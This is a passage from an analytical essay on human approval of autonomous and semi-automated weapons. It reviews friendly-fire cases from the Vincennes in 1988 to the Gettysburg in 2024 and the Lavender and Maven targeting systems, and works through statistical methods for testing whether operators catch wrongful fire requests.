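He proposes that designers decide in advance what a weapon may do in its degraded state. It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, track targets, relay data, move or return. It might also still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but need fresh confirmation from outside for others. A drone that has lost its link but still has a clear view of its target might then finish an attack on a tank its pilot had locked onto, but would not search for another.

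A drone that may only watch when no answer comes will not attack the troops below, so an enemy who knows the rule will jam its signals wherever the protection is worth the effort. But jamming protects only against weapons that depend on those signals. Cable-guided drones and artillery can still attack, and the jammer's transmissions help an opponent find it.

The slow rule gives the enemy another opening, because brief interference can now suspend permission to fire for much longer than the interference lasts. With a single threshold, however, the enemy could influence when the weapon was allowed to fire by briefly letting the evidence look good. The longer suspension is the safer failure for a weapon used near civilians.

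The objection to holding fire by default is strongest for a defensive weapon, because people at the base die if the gun waits too long. A cable keeps the operator in contact when the enemy jams the radio, but it can't clear a camera's view or shorten a queue of requests. The commander could let the gun fire without an answer at objects that cross empty ground faster than any light aircraft, if two separate sensors agree. The gun should still hold fire by default on a slow object that the camera can't identify, so the people at the base need an alarm and a shelter they can reach within a minute.

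## What happened in combat

Air-defence crews have often fired on objects that nobody could identify. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) explained that for years an aircraft had to prove it was friendly. If it failed, a crew would almost certainly judge it hostile and attack it. The best-documented mistakes involve crewed ships and missile batteries rather than robots, but their crews faced the same choice as the operator of the base-defence gun. They had a machine's picture of an aircraft and little time to judge it.

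### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, and its captain, Will Rogers, personally gave the order to fire, so Aegis was in effect in consent mode.

The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of a possible threat. He was fighting Iranian gunboats with only one working gun, and at one point the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that it heeled over. The aircraft had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters shared with airliners, and was heading straight for his ship.

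Aegis accurately tracked the aircraft, which was above 13,000 feet and still climbing when the ship fired. But Aegis could not recognise aircraft types, so the crew had to identify it. A sailor queried its transponder, reported a military code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

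The airliner was not transmitting that code. The sailor had pointed the query at the area around Bandar Abbas, and the equipment didn't follow the aircraft unless someone moved the setting by hand. The code may have come from another aircraft near the airfield. Snopes reports that none of the ship's consoles showed the military code, but according to the official review it appeared once or possibly twice. It is therefore unclear how far the equipment misled the sailor.

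The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The crew gave the captain correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the sailor who relayed tactical information began to report that it was descending, as an attacking jet might. Three others also believed it was descending, perhaps only because they had heard him. The captain gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the sailor's first report of a descent.

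The crew had also warned the aircraft by radio and received no answer. Snopes counts seven calls, all on emergency frequencies. Nobody tried the air traffic control frequencies, where an airliner was most likely to respond.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and concluded that the captain had acted reasonably. He held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. He also argued that the F-14 label had made little difference, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. This argument defends the captain but makes the procedure look alarming, because if radio silence was enough to keep an aircraft in that category, the crew could have read every display correctly and still shot down the airliner.

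Crowe was also reviewing findings that contradicted his own public statements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had first said that the aircraft was diving and outside its usual air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

The shooting is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, because the crew thought they were repeating what Aegis showed. Crowe therefore recommended work on the displays, including a way to mark an aircraft as ascending or descending on the large screen. He also said that a senior officer should confirm any report that changes the tactical picture just as the captain is about to fire. The Secretary of Defense withdrew an administrative censure of one officer.

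The opposite mistake had helped shape the rules the captain was following. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the frigate never fired back. The Navy then made clear to its commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

### The two Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main missile-defence system, has a consent mode, called semi-automatic, and a veto mode, called automatic. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen.

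The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and so as a threat to the battery. The aircraft had not answered the battery's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly transponder should answer automatically. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the crew had about a minute to decide. The lieutenant in charge accepted the label and approved the shot. The ministry's inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms.

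A Patriot battery operating in a different mode shot down the F/A-18. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by keeping Patriot launchers on standby, so that someone would have to ready them before any launch. On 2 April the screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, expecting to decide about firing afterwards. But the battery was in automatic mode and launched at once. Each interceptor carries its own radar and adjusts its course in flight, as MIT Technology Review describes, which helps explain how a shot at a false track could hit a real aircraft. The standby order protected friendly pilots only as long as everyone remembered that a battery in automatic mode could fire on its own once its launchers were readied.

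The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, conducted the main American review. It found that the IFF system had performed very poorly. Exercises had already revealed the problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board also found that batteries received little information from other radars, so a crew could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

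When friendly flights far outnumber missiles, even software that rarely makes mistakes can produce unreliable missile labels, as with the light aircraft and the base-defence gun. If Patriot's software had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile (a hypothetical rate), the screens would have shown about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, drew on several decades of research on how people and machines work together in combat systems. He blamed the way the Army had automated Patriot and trained its crews more than individual carelessness. Crews drilled until they were fast but had little practice at judging doubtful tracks, and their job left them watching a system that nearly always seemed right. The loss of the Tornado supports his view. A person had to approve that shot and did so without catching the mistake, so requiring consent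 mode alone would not have fixed the problem.

The same trust helped the crews against real missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

An Army briefing soon afterwards recommended running Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). It also urged commanders to set aside safe areas for friendly aircraft and to avoid "autonomous fire units", air defenders' usual term for batteries working without contact with a headquarters. The Defense Science Board wanted to give operators more control through new software, displays and training. But it expected aircraft and missiles to attack at the same time in future wars. Operators would then have more to judge, without any extra time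 to do it.

### The Gettysburg

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement. The cruiser fired at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets as they were returning to land on the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The missile fired at the second jet passed one or two plane-lengths behind it.

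The Navy says the captain decided to fire both shots, so a person approved them. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship launched the two missiles within about a minute. Unlike the captain of the Vincennes, he does not appear to have lacked time. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that sailors on watch across the carrier's group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

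The ship's equipment had been giving its crew unreliable information for weeks. The IFF system and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, both failed intermittently. On the night itself, Link 16 was down for about three hours, but it came back more than two hours before the shooting. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar.

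Shortly before the shooting, a new watch took over the ship's combat centre. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF system was faulty, so they saw the returning jets as unknown contacts. The crew believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, and took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those the Houthis had fired earlier. The fault made friendly aircraft look as suspicious as hostile ones, so the lack of a friendly reply was not evidence of a threat, but nobody had told the operators about the fault.

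The carrier staff's lawyer was the first to warn them, having noticed that the display marked the supposed missile as friendly. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

The investigation found that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that the admiral commanding the group should have prevented the second shot. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning that day's strikes.

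The official documents differ on what was to blame. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough to stop a mistake. It omits the faulty equipment that the investigation describes. This is close to what Elish called a moral crumple zone, although the captain had more time and evidence than most operators she wrote about.

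Officials told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. The captain handed over command in January 2025, which The Washington Times describes as the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy says it took action against those involved but has declined to say what it did.

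### The war with Iran in 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US F-15Es crashed in Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter, rather than a ground battery, had shot the jets down.

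No inquiry appears to have published its findings, so nobody can yet say what the screens showed or how long anyone had to decide. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports that three Iranian pilots told state television their raid had caused the confusion, though they had an obvious reason to claim credit. If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, the case may have little to do with automation. People misidentified aircraft long before software helped identify them, so any fair judgment of a weapon that asks before firing has to compare it with pilots and gunners who decide without such a system.

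### Software that suggests targets

Most of the evidence about very fast approval comes from Lavender and Maven, which are decision-support systems rather than robots that wait for permission to fire. They propose targets to staff officers, who may approve an attack hours or days before it happens. Both are relevant because a person has to accept or reject a machine's suggestion, often many times in a row.

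In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said an internal check had found that the software was wrong about one time in ten. If that rate held for all 37,000, the software had wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

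The base-defence operator in the earlier example also needs twenty seconds to judge a target, but uses the time to compare an image with a radar track. An officer who checks only that the target is male will notice if the machine has marked a woman by mistake, but he will approve nearly all its other mistakes, however long he looks.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. The Washington Post disputed this in December 2024. Its sources said the military had at first required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier said some units had attacked without any confirmation. The military may have described its rules accurately but been wrong about what some officers did. Both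 newspapers relied on anonymous sources, and no independent inquiry has had access to the records that could settle the matter.

Maven is an American system that combines satellite images, drone video and other data, and proposes targets. In 2024 a US targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with it, compared with 30 without it. This cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. These figures don't show whether the software only spares him the work of collecting files, which would be harmless, or also replaces his examination of them, which would be dangerous.

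In March 2026 The Washington Post reported that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets for the campaign against Iran, with coordinates and an order of priority. The American commander in the region said that people would always make the final decision to shoot. Neither account gives the time officers spent on each target or the number of suggestions they rejected. Maven's use in Iran is therefore evidence that armed forces now approve machine-suggested targets on a large scale, but it provides little evidence about the quality of those approvals.

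### Mistakes in both directions

The four older shootings went wrong in different ways.

| Case | The equipment's part | The people's part | What could have exposed the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Transponder query stayed on the airfield | Reported a climbing aircraft as descending | The altitude on the ship's own displays |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Labelled an aircraft as a missile | Accepted the label | Information from other radars |
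| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Showed a false missile and launched automatically | Readied the launchers without allowing for the mode | A clear display of the mode |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and Link 16 failed repeatedly | Believed that every jet had landed | A call to the carrier, which was still recovering jets |

Closer attention to the Aegis data would have corrected the altitude reports on the Vincennes, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed to doubt their system more. A general instruction to trust the software, or to distrust it, would have helped in one case and done harm in the other. The crews needed to know which information was reliable at that moment. The Aegis altitude data was reliable in 1988 and the Gettysburg's IFF was unreliable in 2024, but this knowledge did not reach either ship's captain.

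In three of the four shootings, the aircraft also failed, or seemed to fail, to identify itself. The airliner's pilots did not answer the radio, the Tornado did not return the coded reply, and the Gettysburg's crew could not rely on the equipment that detects such replies. Each crew took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility, but an innocent aircraft can seem silent because its transponder is broken, its pilots are on another frequency or the ship's receiver has failed.

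Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defends human approval on different grounds. He accepts that people make mistakes, but points out that someone can halt a failing weapon in consent mode before it does more damage, whereas a faulty autonomous weapon could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition. Several weapons of the same type could also fail together.

The Gettysburg case partly supports his view. The ship targeted three friendly jets and fired at two. If Aegis had been set to fire by itself at anything labelled as a cruise missile, the third jet would probably have been in much greater danger, because nobody ordered a halt for almost five minutes. But the captain's mistaken belief carried over from the first jet to the second, as a software fault would have. Waiting for approval limits the damage only if the person giving it learns of the mistake before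 the next request arrives. In this case, the pilots under fire had to report the mistake themselves.

The attack on the Stark showed that a crew that holds fire too long can lose more people than the Gettysburg put at risk. The Navy responded by making it easier to fire early, and 14 months later the Vincennes did so. After Patriot's mistakes, reviewers recommended more human control, which would make it harder to stop the heavy attacks the Army had designed the automatic mode to handle. Each correction was a reasonable response to the previous disaster but raised the risk of the opposite kind.

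### Why the record gives no error rate

Counting these cases doesn't show how often human approval fails, as the Patriot figures illustrate. Patriot crews engaged two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But they are known to have engaged only nine real missiles and those two aircraft, so friendly aircraft made up 18% of the 11 engagements. Neither figure measures how well the operators checked the software. Most of the 41,000 flights never produced a label that anyone had to judge, and the 11 engagements leave out every target at which a crew decided not to fire.

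A weapon that asks before firing should be judged by the share of its wrongful requests that people approve. Suppose Patriot's software mistook 20 friendly aircraft for missiles during the war and crews caught 18 of the mistakes. They would have approved 10% of the wrongful requests. If the software made only two such mistakes and crews caught neither, they would have approved all of them. The casualties and inquiries would be the same in both cases, so we can't work out the share from them.

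Decisions not to fire are rarely recorded, because when a crew refuses a false target there is usually no wreckage and no investigation. The review of the Vincennes shooting mentions that, one day earlier, the cruiser USS Halsey had warned away an Iranian F-14 that looked threatening. That successful decision not to fire is on record mainly because the Vincennes then shot down an airliner. The case of the third Super Hornet is known for the same reason.

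Successful approvals are easier to find, but are reported as totals. On the night the Gettysburg fired at its own side, the carrier's group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Counting only that night, two of the six targets were friendly. The Houthis had by then tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times, and over 30 American warships took part in the fighting, so the share of friendly targets across the whole campaign is almost certainly far lower.

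Those successes are good evidence that warships with human crews and highly automated weapons can defend themselves against drones and missiles for months. But they are poor evidence about human approval, because a tally of destroyed missiles doesn't distinguish shots that an operator considered from those that someone approved out of habit or that the ship fired automatically. Even an operator who approved everything would have an excellent record when nearly every object was a real missile.

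Friendly fire is also overrepresented among well-understood cases, compared with civilian deaths on the other side, because it is easier to investigate and there is more reason to do so. A navy that shoots down its own jet can interview the pilot and check the ship's logs, and it has a strong reason to find the cause. After an attack on the wrong person in Gaza, or an attack by a drone in Ukraine whose computer burned with it, there may be nobody able or willing to establish what the machine reported.

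No navy appears to have published a count of how often its ships' software mislabelled an aircraft and how often someone stopped the shot. Navies could make one from recordings like those of the Vincennes in 1988, which were good enough for investigators to time the firing order to the second and check the crew's reports against the radar.

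## How to test the arrangement before relying on it

Combat records leave out most of the wrongful requests that crews refused. Testers know what every object is, so they can count the mistakes an operator catches as well as the ones the operator misses.

Testers have to assess the gun and its operator together, because good software and a good operator can still perform poorly as a pair. One way is to use the same recorded targets to test the software alone, operators who can't see its labels, and operators who can. If the operators who see the labels approve as many wrongful shots as the software would have fired by itself, they are delaying the gun's fire without reducing wrongful shots.

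### What to measure

| Measure | How to get it |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the alarm to the operator's first touch of the request |
| Time to answer | From the alarm to a yes or no, including the share of answers that miss the deadline |
| Requests refused | Counted separately for rightful and wrongful requests |
| Planted wrongful requests approved | Counted for each operator as well as for the whole crew |
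| Missing requests | Every engagement compared with the testers' own list of objects that required a request |
| Expired requests | Counted separately from refusals |
| Permission state over time | A continuous log of what the software could do, beside what the screen displayed |

Missing requests are the easiest errors to overlook because the operator never sees them. If the gun fires without asking at an ultralight aircraft that its software has labelled "drone, 0.99", the error doesn't lower the operator's score. Testers therefore need to decide before the test which objects require a request under the commander's rules, and track those objects with their own instruments.

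Burak Oktenli argues in his second Modern War Institute essay that US test rules already cover most of what is needed, but do not make it standard to record the permission state over time. He wants testers to plot that state while they jam or deceive the weapon. The plot would show whether the weapon loses permission at the declared point, whether it regains permission too early, and whether short pulses of interference make it switch back and forth.

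The earlier example of fluctuating confidence shows why counting shots isn't enough. Suppose the commander specified the slow rule for regaining permission, but a programmer installed the single threshold by mistake. For a total of 16 of those 30 seconds, the gun could fire without asking when it should have had to ask. A tester who looked only at shots would miss the fault unless the gun was ready to fire during one of those intervals.

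### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

If an operator approves 200 requests out of 200, testers can't tell from that record alone whether the operator examined each one and found that the software was right, or pressed "fire" without looking.

An operator who refuses a few requests may still not be catching the wrongful ones. Suppose 59 of 2,950 requests are wrongful, which is 2%. A perfect operator refuses those 59 and approves the other 2,891, for an approval rate of 98%. An operator who refuses 59 requests at random also has an approval rate of 98%, but approves about 58 of the 59 wrongful ones. Testers can tell the two operators apart only by using requests whose right answers they already know.

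The test must also count the justified requests to fire that the operator refuses. Otherwise, an operator who refused every request would get a perfect score while letting every drone reach the base.

### How many wrongful requests a test needs

A reviewer might want 95% confidence that operators approve fewer than 5% of wrongful requests. If operators approved 5%, the chance of their refusing all of n planted wrongful requests would be 0.95ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 58 requests and 4.8% for 59, so the test needs 59 planted requests, and operators must refuse them all.

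If 2% of requests are wrongful, which is a realistic rate, the operators have to answer about 2,950 requests in all. This total depends heavily on the limit the reviewer chooses.

| Share of wrongful approvals to rule out | Planted requests, none approved | Total requests if 2% are wrongful |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 7 | 350 |
| 20% | 14 | 700 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 |

The 63% limit comes from the earlier calculation of expected losses, in which the gun did better with no operator than with one who approved more than that share. On those figures, seven planted requests are enough to show that an operator is better than none, but it takes many more to show that the operator is a reliable check.

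The test is also hard for a good crew to pass. A crew that approves only 2% of wrongful requests would approve at least one of the 59, and so fail, about 70% of the time. A fairer version uses 153 planted requests and allows up to three approvals, which gives the same assurance and lets that crew pass about 63% of the time. Testers must choose the version before they start. If they repeat the short test whenever a crew fails, a bad crew will eventually pass. The West Point cadets deferred to wrong advice about 8% of the time, and a crew that approved 8% of wrongful requests would pass the 59-request test less than 1% of the time.

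The arithmetic holds only if the planted requests are independent trials. Showing the same light aircraft 59 times mostly tests whether operators remember it. A crew's average can also hide a weak member. If 12 operators get five planted requests each, an operator who approves one wrongful request in five has about a one-in-three chance of refusing all five.

Expired requests can also distort the results, because in consent mode the gun holds fire when a planted request expires, which can make an overloaded operator look careful. At one request a minute, when 45% of answers come too late, about 27 of the 59 planted requests would expire. If the crew correctly refused the other 32, that would show only that it approves fewer than about 9% of wrongful requests. To get 59 answers in time, testers would need about 108 planted requests among 5,400, which would take 90 hours. Even then, the expired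 requests probably include the hardest ones, so leaving them out makes the crew look better than it is. In veto mode the gun fires when a wrongful request expires, so each of those counts as a failure.

### Why testers shouldn't pack the test with errors

Making half the requests wrongful would cut the test from 2,950 requests to 118, but it could overstate how well operators catch wrongful requests when these are rare. People are better at finding things they see often. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

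*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the same pattern in experts. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

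In these two studies people missed rare targets 2.5 to about 4 times as often as common ones. If the same ratios held for a gun crew, operators who approved 5% of wrongful requests in a packed test would approve roughly 12% to 21% in service. Nobody has shown that they do, and the tasks differ, since the gun's operator judges an object that the software has already pointed out, whereas a radiologist has to find the tumour first. But the direction of the error is clear enough that a reviewer should treat the result of a packed test as a best case.

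Some of these misses may happen because people press the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that most of the effect disappeared in their task when people could correct their last answer. For a gun, this suggests testing a short delay after approval in which the operator can cancel the shot, though the delay would use some of the time budget.

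A test in which half the requests are wrongful is still useful as a first step, because if a crew fails it, there is little point in spending weeks on the realistic version.

### What the American rules require

Directive 3000.09 requires "rigorous" verification of hardware and software and "realistic" testing, including against adversaries who adapt. It leaves the procedures to other documents. The most relevant is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing, where typical users test a system in conditions close to combat. The manual applies to software that learns from labelled examples, as the gun's recognition software does, but not yet to generative AI or software that learns by trial and error.

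The manual rightly requires independent testers to keep a set of test data that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. The test strategy must also include a plan for evaluating the human and machine as a team. Testers must check whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm.

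The manual gives much less guidance on how to measure any of this. In it, "response time" means the time the system takes to respond to its user, and "workload" means how much work the system can handle. It does not require testers to time the operator's answers, plant wrongful requests, report refusals or use a minimum sample. The clause on unexpected behaviour could justify the 59-request test, but a hurried tester might try to satisfy that clause with a questionnaire.

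Precision, one of the measures the manual requires, can also mislead. For this gun, it is the share of objects labelled "drone" that are drones. Suppose the software recognises every drone and mistakes 1% of light aircraft for drones. On a test set of 500 drones and 500 light aircraft, its precision is 99%. In the earlier example, with 20 drones and 500 aircraft in a year, its precision is 80%. According to the manual, test data should represent operations, and a reviewer should check that this includes how often each kind of object appears.

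The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers earlier testing and is advisory, recommends different tests for different modes. For consent mode, testers should concentrate on whether the interface communicates the machine's recommendation and lets people make informed decisions. For veto mode, they should also evaluate how well people respond to alerts. The testing recommended for consent mode seems too light, since an operator may have a clear display and still approve every recommendation. The guidebook describes the Pentagon's measures for teams of humans and machines as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

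The guidebook also describes system-theoretic process analysis, an inexpensive way to find faults before a test begins. Analysts take each command in a system and work out what happens if it is missing, is given when it shouldn't be, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough. One team did this before flying an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The team found some ambiguous handoffs between human and software, among other problems, and identified 50 additional safety-critical issues that led to 49 changes in the test procedures. For the base-defence gun, the analysis would cover a request that the gun never sends, sends needlessly or sends too late, and one that stays on the screen after it has expired.

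Other specialists also see gaps in the measures. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) noted that test pilots have standard scales for rating an aircraft and their own workload, but that no such scale exists for aircraft with AI systems. CNAS (2025) warned that technical measures of software may not correlate directly with the system's performance in operations.

### Few public results, and fewer people to check them

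No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a lethal weapon and its operators in this way. The West Point experiment used pictures of aircraft rather than a weapon, and no figures were released on the operator's decisions in Swarm Aero's live-fire exercise. Armed forces may have better results that they have not published.

The public may now see less of this testing. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon was withholding unclassified test reports. The Pentagon's independent test office, which issued the manual, has also shrunk. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, GAO, shows that the office had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. It oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025, a drop only partly due to staff cuts. According to GAO, the remaining staff had more work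 than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

A buyer should not assume that an independent office has checked the operator's role. The contract can require the manufacturer to hand over the raw log of every request, including the time, the answer and what the object actually was, so that someone else can repeat the calculations.

### After the gun enters service

A crew that passes a test may fail it months later, because its skills can fade while the machine does the identifying. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. Pressure from commanders can also make operators less careful. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. Commanders who want that speed may come to see careful operators as slow.

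Shorter answer times and fewer refusals are warning signs, but both can have innocent explanations. Operators get faster with practice, and they refuse less when a software update removes false alarms. If real refusals fall but the crew still refuses planted requests, the software or the traffic has probably changed, whereas if the crew starts approving planted requests too, its own behaviour has changed.

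Airport security tests its screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and a base could test its operators in the same way by planting requests that they should refuse. A base with 20 real requests a day that planted one for every 20 real ones would plant about 30 a month. It could raise an alarm when operators approve three or more of the 30. A crew that approves 2% of wrongful requests would set off this alarm by chance in about 2% of months. A crew that approves 10% would set it off in 59% of months, and one that approves 20% in 96%. The alarm would therefore catch a collapse in attention quickly but would be slower to catch a gradual decline.

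The base should track drift toward looser modes separately, because a gun that requests authorisation less often also produces less evidence about its operators. The log should record the hours spent in each mode and how often officers renew temporary permissions. If each watch renews a two-hour permission to use veto mode over empty ground without checking the map, the permission becomes permanent in effect.

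*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a useful model for banks that use AI agents. A claim that an agent is reliable applies only to a particular configuration and expires after a set period, or earlier if something important changes. A claim about human approval fails if the logs show "reflexive acceptance". Under the same model, a test result for an armed robot would cover one software version, one screen design and one set of rules, and would lapse when any of them changed.

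The base needs to decide in advance how it will respond to each signal, because a crew under attack will find reasons to keep the looser mode.

| Signal | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The gun fires without a request that its rules required | Consent mode for every target until engineers find the cause |
| The screen and the log disagree about the mode | The same |
| Operators approve three of the last 30 planted requests | A second person must agree to each shot until the crew passes a new test |
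| Median answer time falls by half | Extra planted requests, and a second person for each shot if operators approve them |
| Officers renew a temporary veto permission for a third day | Consent mode unless a commander outside the base approves another renewal |
| New software, camera or radar settings | Consent mode until the gun passes a replay of old recordings |

When operators have stopped checking requests, consent mode is the wrong remedy because it sends them more requests, so the remedy in the table is to add a second person. Two people looking at the same screen may make the same mistake, so the second should judge the object before hearing the first one's answer.

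### What no range can reveal

Some errors are too rare to measure in a practical field test. To show with 95% confidence that the gun fires without asking at fewer than one light aircraft in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 passes without one such shot. At 500 aircraft a year, that would take 60 years. Simulation can provide that many passes, but only with the aircraft, weather and faults that someone thought to include.

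A range also can't reproduce the stakes of combat. Operators in a test know that nobody will die, and they probably know that some of the requests are false. In combat, an operator whose friends died in a drone attack the night before may approve every request, and one who has just killed a civilian may refuse every request for a week. According to the Pentagon's guidebook, measures of human and machine teams assume that people respond predictably, an assumption that may not hold under stress.

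A two-week trial also can't show how an operator behaves after eight months in which every real request was rightful. A test with fresh equipment and a fully briefed crew would not have reproduced the situation on the Gettysburg, where a new watch didn't know about a fault, unless the test's designers had planned for it.

On a test range, people from the same side play the enemy, and they know the weapon's manual and have a limited budget. A real enemy can study the gun for months, learn which objects it ignores instead of referring to its operator, and build a drone that looks like one of them.
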